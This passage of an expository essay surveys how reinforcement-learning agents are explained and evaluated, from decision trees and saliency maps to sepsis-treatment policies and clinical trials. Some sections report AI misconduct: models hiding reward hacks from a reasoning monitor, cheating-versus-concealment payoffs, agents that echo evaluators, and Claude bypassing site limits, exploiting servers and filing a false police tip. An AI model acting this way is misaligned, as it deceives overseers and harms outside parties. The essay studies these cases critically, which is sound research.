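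VIPER also trains the tree more on situations where mistakes matter most, as measured by the gap between the network's Q-values for the best and worst actions. A situation with Q-values of 10 and 0 has a gap of 10, so it is 100 times as likely to appear in the tree's training sample as one with values of 10 and 9.9, where the gap is 0.1. Bastani and colleagues produced trees that scored as well as the original networks, and proved that one of them could never lose a simplified version of Pong, which is much harder to prove for a large network.

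However, a tree can score as well as a network while making different choices. If the two agree on 99% of 10,000 decisions, then for 100 patients the tree explains a choice the network did not make. Those may well be the unusual patients whose treatment most needs explaining. An auditor can find these disagreements by running both programs, but will have more trouble noticing when the programs make the same choice for different reasons. In the hospital where every patient over 80 had weak kidneys, a tree that tests age could make the same choice for every past patient as a network that responds to kidney function.

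The simplest solution is to use the tree and discard the network, so that the tree's tests are the actual reasons for each choice. In *Iterative Bounding MDPs*, Topin, Milani and colleagues (2021) train an agent to behave as a decision tree from the start. Before each decision, the agent knows only the widest possible range for each input, such as 0 to 100 cartons in stock. It can act on that range, or accept a small reduction in its reward to find out whether the stock is below a certain number, which narrows the range. Because the agent bases its choices only on these ranges, researchers can write out its tests and actions as a tree that matches its behavior exactly.

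This removes the copying error, but the agent may perform worse because it can use only a few simple tests. The tree also has to stay small. With ten tests on every path, it can have 1,024 endpoints. The inputs have to mean something to people too, since a doctor learns little from a test on one pixel of a scan.

### Saliency maps and interventions on the game

For agents that see images, researchers often use saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the screen that most affect the agent's output. One way to make a map is to blur one small patch of the screen at a time and measure how much the output changes. The viewer then has to infer the agent's reason from the map. If the map highlights the ball, for example, the viewer might conclude that the agent is tracking it.

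Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2020), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, reviewed how other researchers had used saliency maps and found that the resulting explanations were often subjective and unfalsifiable. They then tested some of these explanations by editing the state of Atari games. In Breakout, a player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks and can score quickly by opening a tunnel to the space behind it. Saliency maps highlighted the tunnel, which suggested that agents had learned to aim for tunnels. But when the researchers mirrored the bricks to move the tunnel, the highlighting did not reliably move with it.

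In Amidar, a game in which the player moves around a grid and avoids enemies, the saliency maps highlighted the score display. When Atrey and colleagues changed the displayed score in several ways, the agent's play worsened to different degrees, but the maps stayed similar, so they did not show how much the agent depended on the score. The researchers concluded that saliency maps can suggest hypotheses about an agent's behaviour but do not explain it.

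One reason may be that a screen with a blurred tunnel never occurs in Breakout, so the agent's response to it partly reflects how the network handles unfamiliar images. Moving the tunnel to the other side tests the claim about tunnels more directly, because the resulting screen could occur in a real game.

Later work has checked the maps themselves. Huber, Limmer and André (2022), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-Based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, compared five methods on agents for four games. One popular method's maps depended very little on the network's output layer, which turns its internal activity into values for each action. A map that stays the same when that layer is scrambled cannot explain why the agent preferred one action to another. Making the method focus on a specific action fixed this. Bush and colleagues avoided saliency maps in their Sokoban study because interpreting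 them can be subjective.

### Causal explanations of a planner's calculation

Nashed and colleagues look for the reasons for an action in the calculation that produces it. They start with a program that plans from a known model of its environment, and draw a causal graph of the program's calculation. In the graph, rewards and transition probabilities determine each state's value, and those values determine the action. Given a question such as "Why order tonight instead of waiting?", the method searches for variables that caused the choice.

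Suppose the shop's program orders if stock is low or if there is a festival tomorrow, and tonight both are true. Changing either fact alone would not stop the order, so a method that changed one fact at a time would identify neither as a cause. Nashed and colleagues use a definition of cause that avoids this mistake. Low stock counts as a cause because, without the festival, the program would order if stock were low but not if it were high.

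They also give each cause a responsibility score of 1/(1 + n), where n is the number of other variables that have to change before the cause makes a difference. Low stock has a score of 1/2 tonight, and would have a score of 1 if there were no festival.

The same approach can explain a decision by different factors, such as the present stock, the cost of an empty shelf or the probability that the supplier will deliver late. Anyone with the planner can test an explanation by changing that cost or probability and rerunning the calculation. The method is exact for some planning problems, such as those with a fixed number of steps, and approximate for others. In a user study, people preferred its explanations to those of other systems, but this does not show that its explanations are more accurate.

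A model-free agent has no such calculation to examine. Nashed and colleagues note that a network trained by reinforcement learning does not explicitly represent its rewards or transition probabilities, so no explanation method can refer to them. Their own method can still show how the network's inputs affect its choices, but only that. An investigator might recover the transition probabilities through bets, as Richens and colleagues did, but would not know whether the agent had used them to choose.

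A partial alternative is to learn a causal model alongside the policy. Nashed and colleagues describe a 2020 method by Madumal and colleagues that estimates how actions affect other variables while a model-free agent trains. Someone has to supply the causal graph in advance. Even if the learned model describes the environment accurately, the agent's policy need not depend on it, so an explanation based on the model could give the wrong reasons for the agent's choice. Explaining a choice by its expected consequences is one of the tasks where an explicit causal model has the clearest advantage.

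### Written reasoning as evidence

Many language models write out their reasoning before they act, but this doesn't make the other methods unnecessary, because training can change what a model writes without changing what it does. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), Google described a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts known as reward hacks had accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning.

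Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and not part of any production model. By the end, terms related to hacking were 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but features of its solutions that are associated with hacking were 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model did not mention had risen from 11.2% to 36.4%. Someone who read only the reasoning would have wrongly concluded that the penalty was working.

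If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, then for every 100 hacks at the start, 11 of them silent, there were 126 at the end, 46 of them silent. In a comparable run after Google removed the reasoning from view, the model mentioned hacks at about the same rate throughout training. This suggests that the penalty caused the change, but we can't tell from two small runs how large the effect would be in other models.

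Written reasoning is therefore better evidence of what a model did consider than of what it did not. If a model writes that it will rig a test and then does so, the text probably reflects something it really considered. At the end of Google's run, the model still mentioned almost two-thirds of its hacks, so a person who read the reasoning would have caught many of them. But reasoning that mentioned no hack was weak evidence of good behaviour, and it became weaker as training went on. A reader could not have learned this from the text alone. To judge how reliable the reasoning is as a record, a reader has to know whether any training penalty affected it.

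In *Fixed or just hidden?*, Hochberg (2026) uses a simple mathematical model to explain when penalties lead to concealment. Suppose a system earns 10 points for passing a test, whether honestly or by cheating. Hiding the cheating takes extra effort, which subtracts 1 point. The developers then add a 6-point penalty for cheating, but their monitor catches only open cheating.

| Strategy | Expected score on a task it can solve 95% of the time | Expected score on a task it can solve 20% of the time |
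|---|---|---|
| Honest work | 9.5 | 2 |
| Open cheating, before the penalty | 10 | 10 |
| Open cheating, after the penalty | 4 | 4 |
| Concealed cheating | 9 | 9 |

Before the penalty, open cheating earns the most reward on both tasks. Afterwards, honest work earns the most on the easy task, and concealed cheating earns the most on the hard one. Honest work earns nothing on an impossible task. Even if the developers raised the penalty to 10 points and sometimes caught concealed cheating, it would still earn a positive reward on average unless they caught it more than 90% of the time.

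Hochberg finds that two other measures, removing the reward for cheating and rewarding honest reports that a task cannot be solved, do not always favour concealment. Hochberg also proposes comparing the monitor used in training with an independent one. If the training monitor detects less and less cheating while the independent one does not, the model may have learned to hide its cheating from the training monitor. The comparison depends on assumptions about how accurate each monitor is.

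Some models may also control their written reasoning better than others. Cheng reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro still scores higher than all current models on CoTControl, a benchmark that measures this control. A high score makes the text less reliable as an involuntary record of the model's reasoning, though it doesn't show that the model hides anything.

### Training an agent to answer honestly

Another option is to train an agent to answer questions about what it believes. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) study whether training can guarantee honest answers, especially about facts the trainers cannot observe. They call an answer truthful if it is true, and honest if it gives the value the agent considers most probable. For example, a football referee who trusts a mistaken linesman may give an honest answer that is not truthful.

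If an agent is capable enough and has enough information to identify the right answer, its honest answers are provably the same as its truthful ones. This seems encouraging, because trainers who can't see an agent's beliefs could try to make it honest by rewarding correct answers.

People can reward only the answers they think are correct. In one example from Friedl and colleagues, engineers train an agent to judge whether code is correct. Later it meets code with a mistake too subtle for the engineers to notice. An honest agent would report the mistake. An agent they call an evaluation simulator would call the code correct because it predicts that the engineers would approve it. If the engineers judged all the training code correctly, both agents earned the same reward, so they are as hard to tell apart in training as an agent that seeks the coin and one that runs to the end of the level.

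According to the impossibility theorem, a training method may produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent if two assumptions hold. First, the evaluator rewards answers that match its own best guess, and it makes no mistakes in training but would make mistakes under some other conditions. Second, the training method does not favor any agent over another when both do as well as possible in training.

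A second theorem covers evaluators who, during training, make mistakes that an agent can learn to predict. Every agent that always earns the most reward is then an evaluation simulator. For example, if doctors always mistake one kind of severe illness for a mild one, and those patients make up 5% of cases, an honest agent would earn a reward 95% of the time and a simulator 100%. Random mistakes would not give the simulator this advantage, because it could not predict them.

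These results are narrower than the paper's title suggests. The encouraging result and the one about predictable mistakes rely on Richens and Everitt's theorem, so they assume that the agent's answer does not affect the facts that determine whether it is right. The main impossibility theorem doesn't need that assumption. All the results assume that people and the agent describe the world with the same variables. They also cover only questions about the value of a variable, such as whether a patient is severely ill, not questions about what causes what. They therefore don't cover "Why did you withhold treatment?", although an agent could presumably learn in much the same way to give whatever reasons doctors approve of.

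The impossibility theorem also shows only that training may produce a dishonest agent. A training method could favour honest agents for reasons other than their answers. Friedl and colleagues suggest using evidence from inside the network as feedback, but they do not offer a method that works. People can also check some answers later. Astronomers inferred Neptune's existence from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, and Johann Galle confirmed it with a telescope in 1846. A hospital could likewise check some of an agent's answers with blood tests that were not used in training. This would reveal an agent that repeats the doctors' mistakes on those questions, but not necessarily on questions that have no test.

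### What people outside the company can check

How useful these methods are to a patient or regulator depends on what the agent's builder gives them. If a hospital publishes the small decision tree it uses, anyone can trace a decision and dispute one of the tests in the tree. This comes closest to giving grounds that others can check, but it is possible only where a small tree performs well enough. Causal explanations of a planner can go further because they include expected consequences, but they require the builder to disclose the planner's model and are not available for a purely model-free agent.

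Outside specialists could repeat the Sokoban study if they had the network and permission to alter its activity. They could then show that a particular plan influenced a choice, but a patient's family would have to rely on their report. A saliency map, or a decision tree copied from a network that stays in use, gives outsiders a hypothesis that they still have to test on the agent. Anyone can read written reasoning, but only the builder knows how training affected it. Hochberg therefore argues that developers should report incidents, corrections and the results of independent checks to an independent body.

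It is therefore easier to confirm a suspected reason than to rule out an unsuspected one. An auditor who suspects that a hospital's program relies on the ward number can change the number and run the program again. If nobody suspects the ward number, none of these methods is guaranteed to reveal its influence on a large network.

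## What trials and real use have shown

A trial can show that a hospital's program harms patients even if nobody suspects that the ward number is to blame, because the investigators only have to count how many patients recover. Engineers and doctors have run such trials on fusion machines, cooling plants and phone users, but seldom on patients in danger of dying. People usually test an agent on the real system if it practised there or in a simulator, but if it learned from hospital records, they usually judge it from hospital records too.

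### Agents trained in a simulator

A tokamak is a ring-shaped machine for fusion research that uses magnetic fields to hold plasma, a gas so hot that electrons have separated from its atoms. *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning* (Degrave, Felici and colleagues, 2022) describes a model-free agent that set the voltages of 19 magnetic coils 10,000 times a second. The researchers trained it only in a simulator based on the physics of plasmas and electrical circuits, then ran it on the TCV tokamak in Lausanne without further training. It held plasmas in several shapes, including two separate plasmas at once. In one experiment, the typical error was less than a centimetre.

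The researchers also limited the policy. A conventional controller started each plasma and handed control to the policy at a set time. Training episodes ended if the policy broke an operating limit, such as a maximum coil current, and the reward discouraged it from entering conditions that the simulator represented badly. The policy still had weaknesses compared with conventional controllers. A follow-up by Tracey and colleagues improved shape accuracy by up to 65%.

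The plasma-control results are strong evidence of good decisions on one machine. Sensors showed almost immediately whether the plasma had the requested shape, and researchers could repeat a failed attempt. The results aren't evidence that an agent can work without causal knowledge, because the simulator's equations describe how each coil affects the plasma.

A simulator learned from records is riskier, but engineers can still find out if it is wrong. In *Avoiding fusion plasma tearing instability with deep reinforcement learning*, Seo, Kim and colleagues (2024) trained a network on past experiments at the DIII-D tokamak in San Diego to predict a disruptive instability, then trained an agent to keep the predicted risk low. The predictor could have learned something false from the records, as the clinic's simulator did, but the researchers could run the agent on the tokamak and see whether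 the plasma stayed stable.

Viroonluecha, Egea-Lopez and Santa (2022), in *Evaluation of blood glucose level control in type 1 diabetic patients*, trained agents in a simulator to control an insulin pump and found that the agents did better than other controllers. They also ran the comparison in a simulator, so the result doesn't show how well the agents would work for real patients.

In *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained a model-based agent, which learned to adjust insulin doses by interacting with a model of patients estimated from hospital records. They then used it to treat 16 hospital patients under doctors' supervision. The patients' blood glucose fell, and none had a severe episode of low blood sugar. But the trial had no comparison group, and glucose often falls in hospital anyway as staff control meals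 and adjust insulin.

### Agents that learn on the real system

An agent that controls a cooling plant can learn from the plant itself if its mistakes only waste electricity. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (2018), from DeepMind and Google, describes a system that read thousands of sensors every five minutes. It predicted how different settings would affect energy use and chose the most efficient ones that met the safety limits. Energy savings grew from 12% to about 30% over nine months as the system collected more data.

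The operators limited the system to a narrower range than the plant could handle. The system rejected actions when its predictions of their effects were too uncertain, and the plant's local controller checked each instruction again before carrying it out. Staff could take over at any time, and conventional control would resume if the system failed.

That system relied on a trained predictor. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes a later system that learned action values instead. In live experiments at two commercial and institutional sites, it used about 9% and 13% less energy than the existing controls. These are good tests of decision quality because meters measure the outcome and engineers can compare two controllers on the same plant. But the tests cover only decisions inside the safety limits, and in both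 cases the developers reported their own results.

Programs that send health messages can also experiment safely, because a badly chosen message does little harm. Lauffenburger, Yom-Tov and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of using reinforcement learning to personalize communication on medication adherence*, tested a program that learned which kinds of text message led each person with diabetes to take their medicine, as recorded by electronic pill bottles. The comparison group received no messages, so the trial cannot separate the benefit of personalising messages from the benefit of being reminded. Lauffenburger and colleagues call for a comparison with non-personalised messages.

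Aguilera and colleagues (2024) made a similar comparison in the DIAMANTE trial, which was designed to get people with diabetes and symptoms of depression to walk more. One group received daily messages chosen by a learning program, another received daily messages chosen at random, and a third received only a weekly message about mood.

| Trial | People | Comparison | Main result | Who could overrule the program |
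|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, insulin doses | 16 | The same patients' glucose at the start | Average glucose fell from 11.1 to 8.6 mmol/L | Supervising doctors |
| Lauffenburger and colleagues, medication messages | 60 | No messages | Adherence was 13.6 percentage points higher | Recipients, who could ignore the messages |
| Aguilera and colleagues, activity messages | 168 | Random messages, or a weekly mood message | Daily steps rose by 19%, compared with 1.6% and 3.9% | Recipients, who could ignore the messages |

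DIAMANTE provides the best evidence of the three that learning itself improved the decisions. The medication result is less precise, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.7 to 27.1 percentage points. In both messaging trials, outcomes arrived within days and the programs could try many messages on each person. Neither trial provides much evidence about decisions where a single mistake could be fatal.

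### The AI Clinician

Sepsis is a reaction to infection that damages the patient's organs. Doctors often treat it with fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure), but the best doses are uncertain. In *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018) tried to find better doses using the records of about 17,000 intensive-care patients at a Boston hospital.

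They divided each patient's stay into four-hour periods and sorted these into 750 states, using data such as heart rate and existing illnesses. Each of the 25 possible actions combined one of five levels of fluid with one of five levels of vasopressor. The researchers estimated from the records how often each action led from one state to another, then calculated the policy with the highest expected reward. The reward was 100 points if the patient survived for 90 days and minus 100 if the patient died.

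The AI Clinician was therefore model-based, but its model was not causal. Its probabilities described what had followed each dose, which might differ from what the dose had caused. The researchers evaluated the policy on the records of about 79,000 patients from other US hospitals. They reported that its choices were reliably better than doctors' on average, and that mortality was lowest when the doctors' doses matched the policy's.

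No doctor had used the AI Clinician to treat a patient. Both findings were estimates of what would have happened if doctors had followed its recommendations, and such estimates can be wrong for several reasons.

### Why a score from records can mislead

The AI Clinician's score came from importance sampling, which gives more weight to patients whose treatment resembles what the new policy would have chosen. Each patient's weight is

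w = Π π_new(a | s) / π_doctor(a | s), multiplied over all decisions

Here π(a | s) is the probability that a policy chooses action a in state s. Suppose doctors give a drug to one in five patients in some state, and the new policy always gives it. A patient who received the drug then has a weight of 5, because that patient also represents four similar patients who did not receive it and have a weight of zero. After three such decisions, one patient could have a weight of 5 × 5 × 5 = 125.

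If the new policy always picks a single action, one disagreement excludes a patient. Even if doctors agreed with the policy 70% of the time, only about 1% of patients would match it through 13 decisions in a row. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) found this problem in a similar set of sepsis records, where on average only 25 of the 3,855 patients in the test data had treatment that matched the learned policy throughout. Those patients were also unusual, because they had stayed for an average of 3.7 four-hour periods, compared with 13 for all patients.

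The same method can give a high score to a policy that would kill people. When Gottesman and colleagues used one version of it to score a policy of never giving fluids or vasopressors, that policy seemed to do better than the doctors. The only patients whose treatment matched the policy were those who had never needed either treatment, and most of them were not very ill. The score can't correct for this if the records don't fully describe how ill patients were.

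Gottesman and colleagues found that policies learned from patient records tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Nearly all such patients in the records had received aggressive treatment, and many had died. With almost no examples of minimal treatment to learn from, the agent estimated that it might work better.

Gottesman and colleagues also cast doubt on the finding that patients did best when doctors' doses matched the policy's. They drew the same kind of graph for a policy that picked doses at random and for one that never treated anyone. In both cases, mortality was lowest when the doctor's dose matched the policy's. Sicker patients receive larger doses and die more often, so a policy that usually recommends a small dose will tend to match the doctors' doses in patients who survive. Three of the AI Clinician's creators helped write this warning, which appeared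 five months before their own system.

The advice can also depend on arbitrary details of the analysis. Gottesman and colleagues sorted patients' measurements into 100 groups, learned a policy, then repeated the process with different random starting points for the sorting. The new policies agreed with the original on only 26% of treatment choices.

Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, pointed out that in the AI Clinician's published results, too, never giving drugs usually scored higher than the doctors did. They argued that the scoring left out difficult cases in which the policy differed from the doctors, but counted deaths in those cases against the doctors. They also rebuilt the system using data from 5,366 patients. For one patient, their version recommended no treatment for much of a 15-hour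 period when blood pressure was below the recommended minimum.

Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, replied that this evidence came from a different model and a single hand-picked patient. Jeter and colleagues had also included only patients who received both treatments, although one of the hardest decisions is whether to start treatment. Komorowski and colleagues added that their policy gave more vasopressors than doctors did, so it wasn't simply benefiting from a bias towards doing nothing.

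They were right that the rebuilt version is weak evidence about the original. But they agreed with Gottesman and colleagues that giving no drugs scored high because the method counts only the healthiest patients. In doing so, they conceded that the score can be badly wrong. The error may be smaller for a policy closer to what doctors do, but the records don't show how much smaller.

In the policy's defence, Komorowski and colleagues also reported that 22.47% of simulated patients died when treated as the doctors had treated them, compared with 22.5% of real patients. This comparison is a useful check on the program, but it doesn't test the program's advice. The misleading simulator built from the clinic's records would pass the same test. If half of its simulated patients received treatment, as under the doctors, 64.5% would recover, the same share as in the records. The simulator gives wrong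 results only when the agent treats different patients from the ones the doctors chose.

The same group called the system "nowhere near ready" for use as a medical device that recommends doses directly, and said it first needed testing on new patients. In *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare*, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2019) concluded more generally that records are more reliable for refining existing practice than for discovering new treatments. A policy close to what doctors already do will match the treatment of more patients in the records, but doctors will learn less from it for the same reason.

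### Severity hidden in the reward

More recent work shows that these difficulties persist even with better methods and many more recorded facts. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (Rhee, 2026) studied drugs that prevent blood clots, using the records of 44,894 stroke patients in South Korea. The reinforcement learning agents were given 421 facts about each patient, and their reward depended mainly on how disabled the patient was three months later.

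Rhee evaluated the policies by training a separate network to estimate their value. With a standard reward, the learned policy's estimated value was 0.0069 higher than the doctors' (p = 0.048). Adding a penalty when patients got worse early in their stay raised the estimated gain to 0.0101 (p = 0.0002). One step on the seven-level disability scale was worth at least 0.17 in reward, so even the larger gain was at most about 6% of a step.

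Rhee then predicted each patient's outcome from pre-treatment data and rewarded the agent only for outcomes better than predicted. The apparent gain fell to 0.0025, which could easily be chance (p = 0.291). In a perfect evaluation of two fixed policies, subtracting this prediction would lower the agent's and the doctors' scores equally, so the gap between them would not change. The drop therefore suggests that part of the original gain reflected differences in how sick the patients were rather than benefits of treatment. It doesn't prove that the policy was no better than the doctors, especially since the correction may have removed some of the treatment's real effect.

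Rhee also estimated the gain from an agent's own Q-values, which overstated it by a factor of 5 to 131. An agent picks the action with the highest estimated value, which is often one whose value it has overestimated. Its Q-values are therefore a poor substitute for an independent evaluation.

### Vasopressin and the missing trial

The most prominent successor to the AI Clinician makes a narrower decision. *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (OVISS; Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) examined when to add the drug vasopressin for patients whose blood pressure stays dangerously low and who are already receiving norepinephrine, another vasopressor. The agent learned from 3,608 patients in California and decided each hour only whether to start vasopressin.

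Under the learned rule, 87% of 10,217 patients at 227 other US hospitals would have received vasopressin, whereas doctors gave it to 31%. In hours when doctors' decisions matched the rule, the odds of death were 19% lower, after adjustment for recorded differences between patients (odds ratio 0.81, 95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.91).

This evidence is better than the AI Clinician's because it covers a simpler decision and more hospitals, and because the researchers tested how unrecorded variables might affect the result. They calculated that such a variable could explain the whole association if it were linked to both following the rule and survival by a factor of 1.46. By the same formula, a factor of about 1.27 would be enough to make the result statistically insignificant.

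Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026), in *ABC’S of AI*, note that the data did not include which antibiotics patients received or whether doctors had controlled the source of infection. A well-run ward might give antibiotics and control the source promptly, and also start vasopressin early. Its patients would then survive more often even if vasopressin made no difference.

The result also depended on choices in the analysis. It was no longer statistically significant when the researchers used two-hour periods, weighted each part of the reward equally, or lowered the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.95. Murray and colleagues point out that the reward subtracted 20 points for a death but added one point each time the norepinephrine dose fell, so twenty reductions could roughly cancel out a death. They also say that the simple rules used for comparison started vasopressin later than guidelines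 suggest, which made the learned rule look better.

Randomised trials of vasopressin-like drugs have found little sign of a large benefit. Murray and colleagues cite a combined estimate of a 5% lower risk of death, with a confidence interval from 13% lower to 4% higher. A 19% reduction in the odds of death is more than those results would suggest, although the trials did not test the OVISS rule and better timing might make the drug more effective. In CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality*, the critical-care doctor Natalie Achamallah said that OVISS doesn't show that reinforcement learning makes these decisions better than clinicians do.

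A randomised trial could settle the question, but as of late 2026 none appears to have been published for either the AI Clinician's policy or the OVISS rule. The closest trial is VASSPR, which compares two fixed rules in 13 hospitals in Utah and Idaho. According to the *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic* trial, hospitals alternate between starting vasopressin when the dose of other vasopressors is low and starting it when that dose is four times as high. Doctors can depart from the assigned rule for any patient.

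If patients do better with the earlier start, this will support the general direction of OVISS's advice, but it won't show that the learned rule is better than a simple fixed threshold. Testing that would require a trial that assigns some patients to the learned rule and others to a good simple rule.

Other learned treatment policies are at a similar stage. *The Helicobacter pylori AI-clinician* (2025) describes an agent that learned from a European registry to choose treatments for a stomach infection, and its developers warn against using it yet for clinical decisions. According to HospiMedica's *AI Helps Optimize Therapy Selection and Dosing for Septic Shock*, the OVISS researchers plan to introduce their model in hospitals.

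When that happens, doctors will probably not follow the advice exactly. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), 24 intensive-care clinicians saw advice based on the AI Clinician's approach while making decisions about real past cases. They often accepted one part of a recommendation and rejected or delayed another. A hospital trial would therefore measure the decisions of doctors advised by a program, and those decisions might be better or worse than the program's own.

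### Language-model agents on real websites

Language models acting as agents are already in wide use, so evidence about them comes from incidents as well as trials. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases involving its model Claude, some of them on websites run by US federal, state and local government agencies. The company divided them into four kinds:

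- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have
- getting around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee
- using link-shortening services to get around limits on the tool it used to fetch web pages

In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a police department a tip about a homicide. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) quotes the model as saying it recalled "seeing someone matching the description in the area", which a language model could not have done.

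Anthropic observed the actions during its own evaluations and internal use. It briefed the White House, notified each agency involved and said the effects had been minimal. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. This protects outsiders from the tests, but Anthropic will now learn less from them about how Claude behaves on real websites.

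A test that imitates the real web may also fail to show whether an agent would hold back if it knew the harm was real. In September 2026, Anthropic reported on earlier and more serious incidents in which its models had taken offensive actions during cybersecurity exercises. The company altered one transcript to give Claude Mythos 5 stronger signs that it was acting in the real world. The model continued the attack, although it acknowledged a greater chance of real harm.

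These cases show that agents good enough for everyday work can make choices that nobody would approve. They don't show how often this happens, because a list of incidents doesn't include the number of tasks that went well. If an agent acted badly ten times in a thousand tasks, people should probably not leave it unsupervised, but ten times in a billion would be a much better record. They also don't show how much of the behaviour came from reinforcement learning, since these models learn from large amounts of text too.

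These agents had far more ways to cause harm than the cooling controller did. The controller can change a few settings within fixed limits, and staff can reverse the changes. An agent with a web browser can submit any form it finds, and a false tip can't be taken back once a police department has read it.

### Failures that nobody publishes

Published cases probably make learned policies look better than they are. A hospital that drops a disappointing program has little reason to write a paper about it, and a company may regard the failure as a trade secret. Anthropic published its incidents voluntarily, so the number of incidents known from each company depends partly on how hard it looks for them and how much it discloses.

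Selective reporting can create an apparent success even when no policy works. Rhee tried 14 reward designs and described the results of removing severity from the reward. If a team tested 14 useless designs at the usual two-sided 5% level, and the tests were independent, there would be about a 30% chance that at least one seemed significantly better than the doctors. If the team published only that design, it would appear to have found a better treatment.

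## What would justify trusting an agent with consequential decisions

A hospital that knows how often failures go unreported will want its own evidence before trusting an agent. Choosing an insulin dose requires stronger evidence than choosing a text message, because a bad dose can kill, while a bad message wastes a moment of someone's attention. The evidence also needs to be stronger when a mistake can't be reversed, as with an amputation, or when conditions are likely to change after the tests. Good average results won't be enough if a patient or a court can demand reasons for a decision.

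### What a test record proves

Suppose a hospital's program handles 3,000 independent test cases without a failure. If its true failure rate were 0.1%, the chance of seeing no failures would be 0.999^3000, or about 5%. The hospital can therefore be about 95% confident that the failure rate is below 0.1%. In general, after n independent trials without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n.

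That limit applies only to the conditions of the test. Suppose 5% of future patients belong to groups that the tests left out, such as pregnant women, and the program fails with every one of them. If it fails with 0.1% of the rest, its overall failure rate is 0.95 × 0.1% + 5%, or about 5.1%, which is about 50 times the limit the hospital calculated. Three million more clean tests on the original kinds of patient would not have revealed this. The limit also assumes that the tests are independent. A controller that adjusts a cooling plant every five minutes makes 3,000 decisions in under 11 days, but they might all come from one heatwave.

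*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles without its test driver having to intervene. The paper concludes that the car's failure rate is probably less than one per million miles. "Probably" means about 63% confidence here, because a car that averaged one failure per million miles would still have a 37% chance of a clean record. For 95% confidence, the upper limit on the failure rate is three per million miles. The paper adds that the result might stop holding if other drivers got used to such cars and became more aggressive.

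Tests alone cannot establish very low failure rates. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) reports that aviation keeps the rate of catastrophic failure below one in a billion flight hours. Showing this from failure-free flights alone would take one aircraft about 340,000 years of flying. Engineers can get further by combining tests of parts with knowledge of how the parts fail. If each of two sensors is not working for one hour in 1,000, and their failures are independent, both are not working at the same time for about one hour in a million. But independence is a causal assumption, and it would be false if fog could blind both sensors.

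Other kinds of evidence can add to a test record or partly replace it. They all require some causal knowledge, but seldom a complete causal model.

| Form of assurance | What people have to know about causes | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised trial of the whole policy | That chance alone decided who got the policy, and that one person's treatment did not affect another's outcome | Harm to a small group, and later changes |
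| Sensitivity analysis of records | How strongly unrecorded facts could have influenced past decisions | Confounding stronger than the analysts assumed |
| Shield that blocks dangerous actions | Which actions can lead to which dangers | Dangers that its rules or model leave out |
| Deferral of unfamiliar cases to a person | Which differences between cases matter | Familiar-looking cases in which actions have new effects |
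| Staged release with monitoring | How soon harm would appear, and what else could change the results | Delayed or very rare harm |

### Trials of the whole policy

A randomised trial can test a policy without any theory of why it works. *Personalizing a mental health texting intervention using reinforcement learning* (Arévalo Avalos, Rosales and colleagues, 2025) tested a program that learned which kind of supportive message to send each person, and when, to improve their mood. A second group got messages at random, and a third got only requests to rate their mood. Among the 1,121 adults in the analysis, symptoms of depression fell by 25% over 60 days, but the three groups did not differ significantly, so there is little sign that the learning helped. Without the comparison groups, the program would have looked successful. People with milder symptoms did seem to benefit from it, but the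 researchers found this only in an exploratory analysis after the trial.

The researchers left out 97 people in the learning group because a coding error had stopped them from getting the intended messages. That makes sense for testing whether the algorithm works, but a hospital deciding whether to rely on the whole system should count such errors, because the software it installs may have them too. A trial also tests only one version of a program. If the developer retrains it on new data, the hospital needs some reason to think the new version is as good.

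### How much hidden confounding a result can survive

If nobody has run a trial, an analyst can use sensitivity analysis to calculate how strong hidden confounding would have to be to overturn a result from records. *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (Hess, Frauen and colleagues, 2025) measures this strength with a number Γ (gamma), the largest factor by which unrecorded facts can change a patient's odds of getting a treatment. If Γ = 1, unrecorded facts did not change those odds.

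The clinic's records make treatment look harmful. Suppose treatment does nothing, and treated patients did worse only because doctors chose sicker people. Of 1,000 patients, 355 didn't recover. Of those, 230 had treatment and 125 did not, so their odds of treatment were 1.84 to 1, compared with 1 to 1 for all patients. Hidden facts that change the odds of treatment by a factor of 1.84 would therefore be enough to explain the apparent harm, and weaker ones would not. In fact, the doctors treated severe cases at odds of 9 to 1, so Γ was 9. The analyst could not have learned this from the records, but the doctors could have told her that they relied heavily on how ill a patient looked.

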